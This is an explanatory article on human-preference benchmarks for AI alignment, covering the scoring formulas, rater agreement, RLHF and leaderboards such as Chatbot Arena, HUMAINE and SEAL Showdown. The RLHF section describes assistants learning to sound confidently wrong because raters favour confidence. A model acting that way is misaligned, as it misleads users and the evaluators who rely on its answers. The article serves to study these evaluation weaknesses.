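# Human-preference benchmarks for AI alignment and their weaknesses

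## What it means to score alignment by human ratings

A human-preference benchmark scores AI models by people's judgements of their answers. In the most common form, a person types a request, called a prompt, and picks the better of two answers from different language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A statistical formula then turns thousands of these votes into one score per model, and the scores determine the ranking. Developers cite these rankings when they release models. Researchers also use such judgements to address a harder question, whether a model is "aligned", which means roughly that it does what people want and avoids what they would object to.

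Most tests of language models look more like school exams, with a fixed set of questions and a correct answer to each. MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and university subjects, is a well-known example. Such exams are cheap and easy to repeat, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, acknowledge. Their objection is that many complex tasks have no definitive answer to put in the key. Someone who asks for a firm but polite letter to a landlord could receive a hundred acceptable replies, and nobody could list them in advance. These researchers built Chatbot Arena, a public voting site that later became LMArena and is now simply Arena. Arena's launch post of May 2023 gives a similar reason for relying on human comparison: it is very hard to write a program that grades open-ended answers. (The site has since acquired a commercial interest in the method.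 According to Arena's *FAQ*, it supports itself by selling evaluations to companies, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.)

People can often recognise a good reply without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to formalise.

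### Helpful, honest and harmless

"Alignment" has no agreed definition. Under one widely used working definition, an AI is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). This definition comes from an Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021).

A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, does it concisely, and asks for details it lacks. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is candid about what it can and cannot do, and expresses an appropriate amount of doubt. For example, when it claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory content, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice.

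An appendix to the same paper gives a more abstract definition of alignment than the three words do: the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. An assistant whose only desire was to see its user's desires satisfied would be maximally aligned with that user. Under this definition, preference looks like a natural measure. A rater who picks one answer over another reveals a small part of a personal ranking, and a model that keeps producing the answers people pick seems to share that ranking. The inference has a gap, though, because the definition concerns outcomes in the world and the rater has only compared two texts.

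The criteria can also conflict. Suppose a user asks for help building a bomb to use against other people. Full instructions would help the user but harm everyone nearby, so whether instructions or a refusal is "better" depends on whose interests the rater has in mind. Askell and colleagues think it very likely that no AI can be maximally aligned with two different people at once, because any two people have at least some conflicting desires. They leave open whose rankings should count, whether to use people's actual preferences or idealised ones, and how to combine the rankings of people who disagree.

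Bai and colleagues measured this conflict using two sets of choices from paid crowdworkers. In one, the workers asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. A model trained mainly to predict one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both sets could handle each. The team mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It did not focus on honesty, because it believed that other techniques might train honesty more effectively than human feedback alone. So even the people who made HHH the working definition had some doubt about how much ratings could improve honesty.

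### What a rater records

A judgement can take several forms, and each keeps some information and throws the rest away.

| Form | The rater's task | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Pick the better of two answers to the same prompt | 1 for the winner, 0 for the loser | How much better the winner was, and whether either answer was any good |
| Tie | Declare the two answers equal | 0.5 for each | Whether both were excellent or both poor |
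| "Both are bad" | Reject both answers | No winner, and a low opinion of both | Which answer was less bad |
| 1-to-5 rating | Grade one answer by itself | A level on that rater's own scale | Whether one rater's 4 means the same as another's |
| Yes/no error mark | Decide whether an answer contains a given fault, such as a false claim | Presence or absence of the fault | Everything else about the answer |

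*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) codes verdicts from both people and language models as 1, 0 or 0.5, and most leaderboards do much the same. Chatbot Arena chose pairwise comparison because Chiang and colleagues found it difficult to hold a large crowd to one grading standard, and asking which of two answers is better avoids the need for one. If a lenient rater gives nearly everything a 4 and a strict rater gives nearly everything a 2, a model's average grade depends heavily on who graded it. Differences in leniency cancel out when each rater compares two answers side by side.

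However, pairwise comparisons don't measure whether either answer is acceptable. If two answers both state a dangerous dose of a medicine, the better-written one may well get a full win. A rater marking errors would fail both, provided they knew the right dose. Chatbot Arena has a "both are bad" button, but a formula that accepts only 1, 0 and 0.5 can either count that vote as a tie or ignore it. Either way, the score doesn't reflect that the voter found both answers bad.

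Some organisations combine the forms. According to Scale AI's *Methodology*, evaluators compare two answers on several criteria, then the company works out an overall win, loss or tie and applies the same statistical method as Chatbot Arena. Scale AI sells human data and evaluation to AI developers, so it too has a stake in how much people trust such scores.

### From votes to scores

The simplest summary of many pairwise votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. It misleads when models face different opponents, because a win over a weak model counts as much as a win over a strong one. Most rankings therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assigns each model a single strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

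P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal strengths give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing. Another way to put it is that the odds of A beating B are exp(a − b) to 1.

Take three models and 100 votes on each pair, with no ties. The figures are imaginary.

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
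|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 75 | 80 | 155 |
| Model B | 25 | – | 75 | 100 |
| Model C | 20 | 25 | – | 45 |

The formula can predict how A would do against C without any votes between them. A beat B by three to one, so a − b must be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. B beat C by the same margin, so b − c is also about 1.10. With C fixed at 0, B is at 1.10 and A is at 2.20. The odds of A beating C are then 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, so A should win 90% of the votes.

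In the table, A won only 80 votes against C. No three strengths can reproduce 75, 75 and 80 at once, so the usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the strengths that make the whole table most probable. With C's strength set to 0, B's is about 0.86 and A's is about 1.72. These strengths imply that A wins 70% of votes against B and 85% against C, and that B wins 70% against C. Each percentage is about five points off, but every model's expected total of wins matches its actual total (70 + 85 = 155 for A, for instance), as it always does with this kind of fit.

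If a fourth model, D, is compared only with C and wins 75 of 100 votes, its win rate is 75%, almost the same as A's 77.5%. But its fitted strength is 1.10, well below A's 1.72, because all its wins came against the weakest model in the group. This correction for opponents' strength is the main reason to prefer the formula to a plain win rate.

People often call such scores "Elo ratings", after the system used in chess, and Chatbot Arena began with Elo. An Elo rating changes after every game by K × (result − expected result), where K is a chosen constant; with K at 32, a win over an equal opponent adds 16 points. Recent games count more than old ones, which makes sense for chess players who improve, but most language models stay fixed after release. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) reshuffled the same 1,000 simulated results and found that the ratings of closely matched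 models were unstable when calculated from a single order. In December 2023 Chatbot Arena's organisers moved to Bradley–Terry, which uses the whole history at once and ignores its order. The new method counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Their announcement, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported similar average ratings and much better estimates of uncertainty.

### What the formula assumes

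The scores mean what they appear to mean only under certain conditions, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, but here they are describing the standard theory.

- Unbiased sampling. The votes have to be representative of how each model performs. If one model happened to receive mostly easy prompts on which voters liked its style, its strength would be too high.
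- Transitivity. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C. Suppose instead that each of three models beats the next in 60% of votes, in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. With equal numbers of votes, the formula gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% everywhere, which is wrong for every pair.
- A connected set of comparisons. Every model needs a link to every other, directly or through shared opponents. If A and B meet only each other, and C and D meet only each other, the votes contain no information about how A compares with C.

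Chiang and colleagues partly answer the worry that these conditions fail. When the site shows some pairs more often than others, it can give more weight to votes on the rarer pairs. They also cite older statistical results under which the fitted scores converge as votes accumulate, with valid margins of error, even if the formula is not exactly true. That seems right, but the scores are then only the best summary of their kind, and the predictions for particular pairs may still be inaccurate.

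The size of the error depends on which two models are compared. The formula assumes not just a consistent order, but that the margins of A over B and B over C determine the margin of A over C exactly. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that produced a winner, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the margin in log-odds was 1.37 times what the formula predicted. The researchers favour the explanation that voters compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ, so the better one wins more reliably than its overall appeal would suggest. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version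 beats the old one, because the published scores are least accurate for that comparison.

### The Arena scale

Strengths such as 0.86 are hard to read, so Arena stretches them onto a scale borrowed from chess. On that scale

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

One unit of Bradley–Terry strength equals about 174 points. In the worked example, A scores 149 points above B and 298 above C. The starting point is arbitrary, so a score of 1,400 has no meaning by itself. For example, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the calculation that fixes one reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and shifts the others to match.

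A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or about 91% of votes. A 100-point lead corresponds to about 64%, and a 2-point lead to 50.3%, a difference few users could notice. Other rankings have adopted the same scale. In *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents on data-science work by human preference, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133.1 points. That gap is large for such rankings, but at odds of about 2.15 to 1, the lower-ranked agent would still win nearly a third of the time.

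The gap in points between two models depends on how consistently people vote as well as on the quality of the answers. Suppose careful voters would prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, which gives A a lead of 191 points. If a fifth of the votes came from people who clicked at random, A's share would fall to 70% and its lead to 147 points, even though neither model had changed.

### Agreement between raters

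Inter-rater agreement measures how consistently different raters judge the same items. Raw agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same judgement. If two people each compare the same 100 pairs of answers and choose the same winner in 75, their raw agreement is 75%.

Some of that would happen by luck. Two people who flipped coins would agree on about half of the pairs. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

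kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater picks the left-hand answer half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 75% raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.50.

Correcting for chance can reverse the impression that raw agreement gives. Suppose two raters check 100 single answers for factual errors, and each flags 10. They flag 3 of the same answers and both pass 83, so their raw agreement is 86%, higher than the earlier 75%. But two people who each flagged 10 answers at random would already agree 82% of the time, mostly by passing the same ones. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.22. The raters hardly agree on the rare errors that the check was meant to find. A percentage is therefore difficult to interpret without the chance level beside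 it, and percentages from different rating formats are not comparable.

Raters can agree on a judgement and still be wrong, since they can share a mistake. When they disagree, it may be because they were careless, because the instructions were vague, or because they want different things from an assistant.

### The same judgements in training

Developers also use human comparisons to train the models that these benchmarks later test, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version that Bai and colleagues describe, people first choose between pairs of answers. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people chose. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write answers that score well.

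Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula to score individual answers rather than whole AI models. Each AI model on a voting site takes part in thousands of comparisons, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a given answer in reward modelling usually appears in only one. A reward model therefore has to generalise from features that chosen answers share, and some of those features may have little to do with quality.

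Suppose raters tend to prefer confident answers even when the confidence is unwarranted. A reward model trained on their choices will probably favour confidence, and an assistant trained with that reward model will learn to sound confident. If similar raters then test the assistant, it will do well, and its overconfidence will look like an improvement. An independent answer key could expose the error, but preference benchmarks exist largely because so many tasks don't have one.

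### Four views of the ratings

People who work on evaluation hold roughly four positions on scoring alignment by human preference. Some prefer recruited raters, usually paid and working to written criteria, because others can check who did the judging and by what standard. Some prefer open voting by large numbers of anonymous visitors, because visitors bring their own prompts and their votes come closer to ordinary use. Some would leave most of the rating to model judges, language models that stand in for human raters, arguing that they are far cheaper and agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Others think preference is the wrong thing to measure, however carefully it is collected, because people can like an answer that is false or that harms someone else.

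## Recruited raters working to written criteria

The case for recruited raters is that other people can check what their scores mean. If a company hires 40 people, gives them written instructions and records who judged what, an outsider can examine whether the raters understood the task, how often they agreed, and whether the instructions described anything worth measuring. The company can also retrain or drop a careless rater and ask raters why they disagree. An anonymous vote on a public site allows very little of this. Supporters argue that a judgement is better evidence when readers know who made it and what question that person was answering, which can be true even if hired raters have no better taste than the public.

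OpenAI learned part of this from a project whose ratings went badly.

### OpenAI's summaries, 2019 and 2020

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI team sent raters at Scale AI instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The researchers later found that they agreed with the raters on only 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% of choices between summaries. Random guessing would have given 25%, so kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was about 0.17 and 0.28. They also called it "perilous" to test a model with the same group of raters that trained it, because the model may have learned the quirks of the rating process.

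A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, attributed the problem to a mismatch between the quality researchers wanted and the quality raters judged. For instance, the earlier raters had favoured summaries that copied from the original. The new project asked raters to choose between two short summaries of a post from the discussion site Reddit. Before collecting most of these choices, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few raters, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. They recruited raters from Upwork, a freelancing site, and from two labelling companies. Each recruit went through paid training and, on some items, immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers dropped recruits who were too slow or who disagreed with them too often.

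The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style. Before seeing the post, raters read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had already known the story. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. In a separate task, raters graded single summaries from 1 to 7, and a summary with any detail absent from the post, however small, could get at most 5 for accuracy.

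The researchers kept checking raters throughout. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare raters, and they dismissed the weakest. They also watched for drift, a gradual change in raters' standards, by including comparisons between one model's summaries and Reddit users' summaries in most batches. The model's share of wins stayed roughly constant.

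On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Chance agreement on a two-way choice is 50%, so 77% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54, a large improvement on 2019 even allowing for the different task. Agreement still ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. A majority vote of three raters matched the researchers more often than a single vote did (77% against 72%), but the team usually collected one vote per pair to cover more pairs.

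In the main test, raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained on human feedback to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which raters might have preferred for their length alone. Correcting for length lowered these models' preference rates by about five percentage points, but the larger feedback-trained model's rate was still about 65%.

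The researchers defined a good summary "according to our judgments" and trained, kept and dismissed raters by that standard, so the 77% agreement can also be read as a measure of how well the raters had learned the researchers' taste. This probably does little harm for summaries of Reddit posts, but it matters more for an assistant that answers medical or political questions. The researchers' agreement with each other rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Some of their earlier disagreement must have come from oversights, although people who discuss a question may also give way to each other.

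### InstructGPT and the choice of criteria

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors had passed a test of how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. The prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models and ranged from story writing to factual questions. The contractors had to infer what each customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear.

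To produce training data, each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time. The final tests used prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. Contractors compared the models' answers, graded each one from 1 to 7, and marked yes or no on eleven questions about it, such as whether it invented facts, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement.

When producing training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first. For the final tests, the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Choosing answer A over answer B therefore meant something different in the training data than in the results. Readers can allow for that because the team published its instructions. On a voting site without instructions, some visitors may put helpfulness first and others safety, and readers can't tell which from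 the votes.

The team first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would later use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These are easier to answer, but they cover less of what "harmless" means.

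The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently didn't raise agreement, but it was meant to find people who notice harm, and they may well disagree more. The team hired the second group to see whether InstructGPT also appealed to people whose choices had not shaped it, a concern the 2019 project had raised. Neither group had written the prompts, and the researchers acknowledged that a contractor could misjudge what a customer had meant.

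### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic supervised its raters much more lightly. In 2021, Askell and colleagues gave simple instructions to American workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers chatted with two models at once and picked the more helpful and honest reply. The team randomised the order of the replies and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so that speed would not reveal which was which.

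The researchers used about 6,000 comparisons to give each model an Elo score. The scores rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the similar scores to the workers' limited training and incentive to finish quickly. If that is right, models of different ability can get similar scores on a preference test because the differences are too subtle for its raters to notice.

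The following year, Bai and colleagues had workers hold longer conversations and choose between two replies at every turn, which typically yielded about four comparisons per conversation. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they selected workers by spot-checking their writing and did not filter them by agreement. They reviewed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. When they later measured agreement between workers and researchers, it averaged about 63%, a kappa of 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. They called this agreement poor. They had told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often chose replies with broken web links.

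In the more distinctive half of the project, workers tried to provoke harmful replies, picking the worse reply at each turn so that a successful provocation could continue. The team later concluded that this had made the data less suitable for training, because the conversations moved only in a harmful direction. The exercise was still informative as a test, because models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Ordinary requests for recipes or essays would probably not have revealed this difference.

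The team then fitted separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its pool of workers changed during the project, and the researchers suspected that the quality of the work had improved, so higher scores later on may partly reflect better raters. Workers also preferred the team's best model to professional writers in about 57% of comparisons, though the researchers said this result should be interpreted with caution.

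### Rating help and safety separately

Some disagreement among raters comes from the question they are asked. When a request is dangerous, such as one for help with a bomb, a rater with a single vote has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and two careful raters may weigh them differently.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it raised none of 14 listed kinds of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for each quality. Raters at first found it hard to think about the two separately, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. About 70 of some 200 candidate raters reached 90% accuracy on a test marked against the researchers' answer key. The researchers also inspected at least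 a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels.

| What raters judged | Agreement between raters | Kappa, if chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Safety alone | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| One overall preference | 61.7% | 0.23 |

When raters gave a single overall preference, the share of labels that passed the researchers' inspection also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%. The conflict between the two goals therefore partly explains the disagreement, but trained raters still disagreed on about a third of the comparisons when asked separate questions. Separate questions also leave somebody to decide later between a more helpful model and a safer one.

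The yes/no safety marks are the easiest of these results to interpret. On the team's test prompts, the original model gave harmful answers 53% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the model after three rounds of training. The same trained model gained 238 points of harmlessness Elo from human raters, which shows that they found it safer than the original but not how often either model gave harmful answers.

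### Fixed test sets

Fresh ratings take time to collect, and a later team cannot repeat them exactly. A fixed test set avoids both problems by storing answers to each prompt, with one already marked as better. A model is scored on how often it picks that answer. This format suits reward models and model judges, which assess answers, but the scores are only indirect evidence of how well an assistant writes them.

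| Test set | Contents | Who decided which answer was better | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH (2021) | About 200 pairs of answers | The researchers who wrote them | 50% |
| HH-RLHF held-out pairs (2022) | 5% of about 140,000 choices from crowdworkers' conversations | The worker in each conversation | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones | Mostly correctness checks by programs, language models and researchers | 25% on most prompts |

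Askell and colleagues wrote about fifty HHH comparisons for each of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and fifty more for other behaviour. No panel of raters voted on them. Bai and colleagues' reward model later chose the answer marked as better 86% of the time. People averaged 75% in another team's test, which Bai and colleagues cite. People therefore disagreed with the key on a quarter of the items on average, either because they made mistakes or because the key partly reflects its writers' opinions.

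The reward model's three most confident errors were all failures of honesty. In the worst, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance, and the other is a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the explanation much higher. Askell and colleagues pointed out another difficulty with using a fixed answer key for honesty, which is that whether "I don't know" is an honest reply depends on the knowledge of the model giving it. Their models did best on the honesty items even though they made things up in conversation.

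The HH-RLHF pairs test how well a reward model predicts the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers. The workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, so a model with a perfect score would reproduce the workers' mistakes as well as their preferences. On a sample of about 320 pairs, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

RewardBench, published in 2024, collected 2,985 prompts with two answers each to compare reward models from different developers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced a competing test, reported that among the best reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results when developers used the models for training.

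Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) considered preference votes too subjective to serve as a target, so the successor, *RewardBench 2*, largely replaces them with answers that can be shown to be right or wrong. An answer to a factual question entered the set only if two language models independently gave the same verdict on its accuracy. Small programs checked whether answers followed instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and researchers verified every maths and safety item by hand. For one group of prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any one right answer.

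The best reward model scored 84.1% overall, with 96.7% on safety but 66.3% on following precise instructions. Scores on the new set were a good predictor of how well a reward model would pick the best of several answers. They were less reliable for RLHF, where a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it came from a different model family than the assistant being trained.

Researchers were still using RewardBench 2 in 2026, including to test model judges. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the judge saw a prompt with four answers in random order and had to name the best. The team excluded prompts with many right answers, leaving 1,763 of 1,865, and set aside 500 of those to develop written guidance for the judge. A good result on this test is evidence that a judge can recognise correct and safe answers. It doesn't show whether people would like those answers, which the older sets, though noisy,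 measured more directly.

### HUMAINE

The most thorough recent use of recruited raters is HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method, and all three authors work at Prolific. The company sells access to paid research participants and, according to its *Product Updates*, offers to help customers design and run evaluations, so it gains if developers conclude that careful recruitment matters.

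They paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Recruitment followed 22 groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. A participant chose any topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns (the median was six), the participant picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions:

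- Core Task Performance and Reasoning
- Communication Style and Presentation
- Interaction Fluidity and Adaptiveness
- Trust, Ethics and Safety
- Overall Winner

Sending both models the same messages keeps the comparison fair but makes the conversation a little artificial, because a follow-up that suits one reply may not suit the other. A small language model checked messages for laziness or disjointedness, and participants had to stop after three warnings. This affected fewer than 1.6% of the sample.

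The first four questions came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities. Many of the ratings rose and fell together so closely that the researchers could not separate the qualities statistically. Participants evidently did not distinguish a model's effectiveness from its reasoning, for example. Any scheme of written criteria faces this problem, because raters may have fewer distinct impressions of a model than there are criteria.

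#### From votes to a census-weighted ranking

An algorithm called TrueSkill chose which models to compare. It kept a running estimate of each model's strength, with a margin of uncertainty, and favoured pairs whose result was hardest to predict. The strongest model will almost certainly beat the weakest, so another vote on that pair adds little information.

The researchers then fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model that treats a tie as an outcome of its own:

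P(A wins) = exp(η) / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = exp(−η) / Z

where Z = exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν. The quantity η is A's advantage over B for a particular rater. It combines the difference in the models' general strength with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The quantity ν sets how common ties are on the question.

Suppose A's advantage is 0.5. If ν is 0.22, equal models would tie 10% of the time, and A wins 67% of comparisons, ties 9% and loses 24%. If ν is 3.71, equal models would tie 65% of the time, and A wins 28%, ties 62% and loses 10%. Establishing the same difference between models takes far more votes on a question with many ties.

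Prolific recruited roughly similar numbers of people in each group so that even small groups had enough votes to analyse. Small groups would otherwise have too much influence on a national average, so the last step weights each group's adjustment by its share of the population in census data. A model's published score is its expected total points from one comparison with each of the 27 other models, with half a point for a tie.

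#### Results

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and DeepSeek's V3 ranked second. Mistral's Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 3 followed, but were too close to rank with confidence, as were many models further down. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th at the time on HELM, a suite of automated tests. The researchers take this as evidence of a gap between technical accuracy and what people prefer.

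The models' ranking depended on who was judging. Petrova and colleagues measured how many places, on average, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and led among them in both countries. Many models were nearly level, so some movement would occur by chance. But the groups were of broadly similar size, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the shift for age was about twice that for politics or ethnicity.

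Rankings also moved with the question. Grok 3 was second for task performance but eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium was second for fluidity and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. (The paper is inconsistent about communication style itself: its results put Gemini 2.5 Pro first on every question, while its discussion gives DeepSeek the lead on that one.)

The tie rates are the most important finding for measuring alignment. Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons on the overall winner and in 65% on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been about equally safe. The researchers also suggest that the conversations rarely tested these qualities, which seems plausible, since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information and the most common subjects included health, sports and cooking. A participant who asks both models about a football result has little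 basis for comparing their ethics. Anthropic's crowdworkers could distinguish between models on harm because their task was to provoke harmful responses.

Petrova and colleagues draw a similar lesson and recommend specialised scenarios, such as conversations about sensitive topics or requests for high-stakes advice. Prolific's *Leaderboards* page now includes a separate ranking of how models behave under pressure.

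The researchers acknowledge that their demographic analysis covers only two countries, leaves out gender and education, and assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. When they checked this last assumption using tie rates, combinations of two traits explained between 7% and 50% of the variation, depending on the traits and the country. The largest estimates are uncertain because some combinations were rare in the sample, with only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK.

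Prolific has kept the leaderboard going since. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026), a Prolific article, reports that it covered 54 models by July 2026. The article appeared one day after OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models and included results for them, so paid panels can evidently work fast when the recruiting system is in place.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, launched in September 2025, also uses known raters but gives them no written criteria. Its voters are verified users of Scale's chat application, with one account each. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports, citing a product manager, that they are unpaid volunteers who get free access to expensive models in return.

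According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application occasionally offers a user who is chatting with one model a comparison with a second, which the user can decline before seeing either reply. The choices are left, right, "both good" and "both bad". Because the comparisons occur in conversations that users were already having, they are closer to normal use than a rating task is.

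When the leaderboard launched, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat led with 1,113 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,094. That ranking used style control, a statistical adjustment for response length, formatting and, in this case, loading time. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked first instead of fourth. Around May 2026, Scale Labs showed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Chat less than a point apart at the top, after 45,500 and 55,200 votes respectively.

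As with HUMAINE, the users' choice of topics limits what the ranking can detect. Claude models that reasoned at length before answering beat their quicker versions on difficult prompts, but most prompts were not difficult, so the extra reasoning gave them no consistent advantage overall.

Scale AI's announcement promised "representative rankings from a global user base", with voters from more than 100 countries. According to the technical report, users come from every inhabited continent, with 32% in Asia and 25% in North America. But 89% have a college degree, the median age is 31, and only 7% are 55 or older. HUMAINE found that age affects preferences more than ethnicity or politics does, so a panel with more older people might well rank the models differently.

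## Open voting by users on Chatbot Arena and similar sites

Anyone can ask a question on any subject on Chatbot Arena and vote on the answers, so its operators don't have to recruit a panel, whose members usually have to be paid. But they know almost nothing about the voters, while the members of a recruited panel are known. By January 2024, nine months after they began collecting data, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in more than 100 languages. By their count, Anthropic's published helpfulness and harmlessness data came from 143 people working in one language.

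### Why the organisers built it

Language models train on much of the public internet, so a fixed test that is online may already be in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, and LMArena (2025) gives it in its leaderboard policy as the reason for running another evaluation. Users keep submitting new prompts, so there is no fixed set of answers to memorise.

Chiang and colleagues sort tests by whether the questions are fixed or fresh and whether answers are graded by a key or by preference. MMLU and weekly programming contests both use answer keys, but only the contests have fresh questions. Some tests use fixed, open-ended questions and have a language model judge the answers. The organisers built Chatbot Arena to cover the remaining combination, fresh questions and human preferences, because they thought this combination came closest to the way people use chatbots.

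Visitors learn which models they compared only after they vote, so a company's reputation is unlikely to sway them. They get free access to leading models, which the organisers hoped would attract people with tasks of their own.

Visitors to these sites vote on answers to their own questions, an advantage over recruited raters that deserves more attention than the organisers give it. OpenAI's contractors had to guess what a customer wanted, whereas a visitor who wants a shorter cover letter knows whether the answer is short enough.

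Developers cannot memorise answers to questions that users have not yet asked, but they can learn what kind of answer tends to win. Some have also privately tested several unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena, which Singh and colleagues say biases the scores.

### One vote from start to finish

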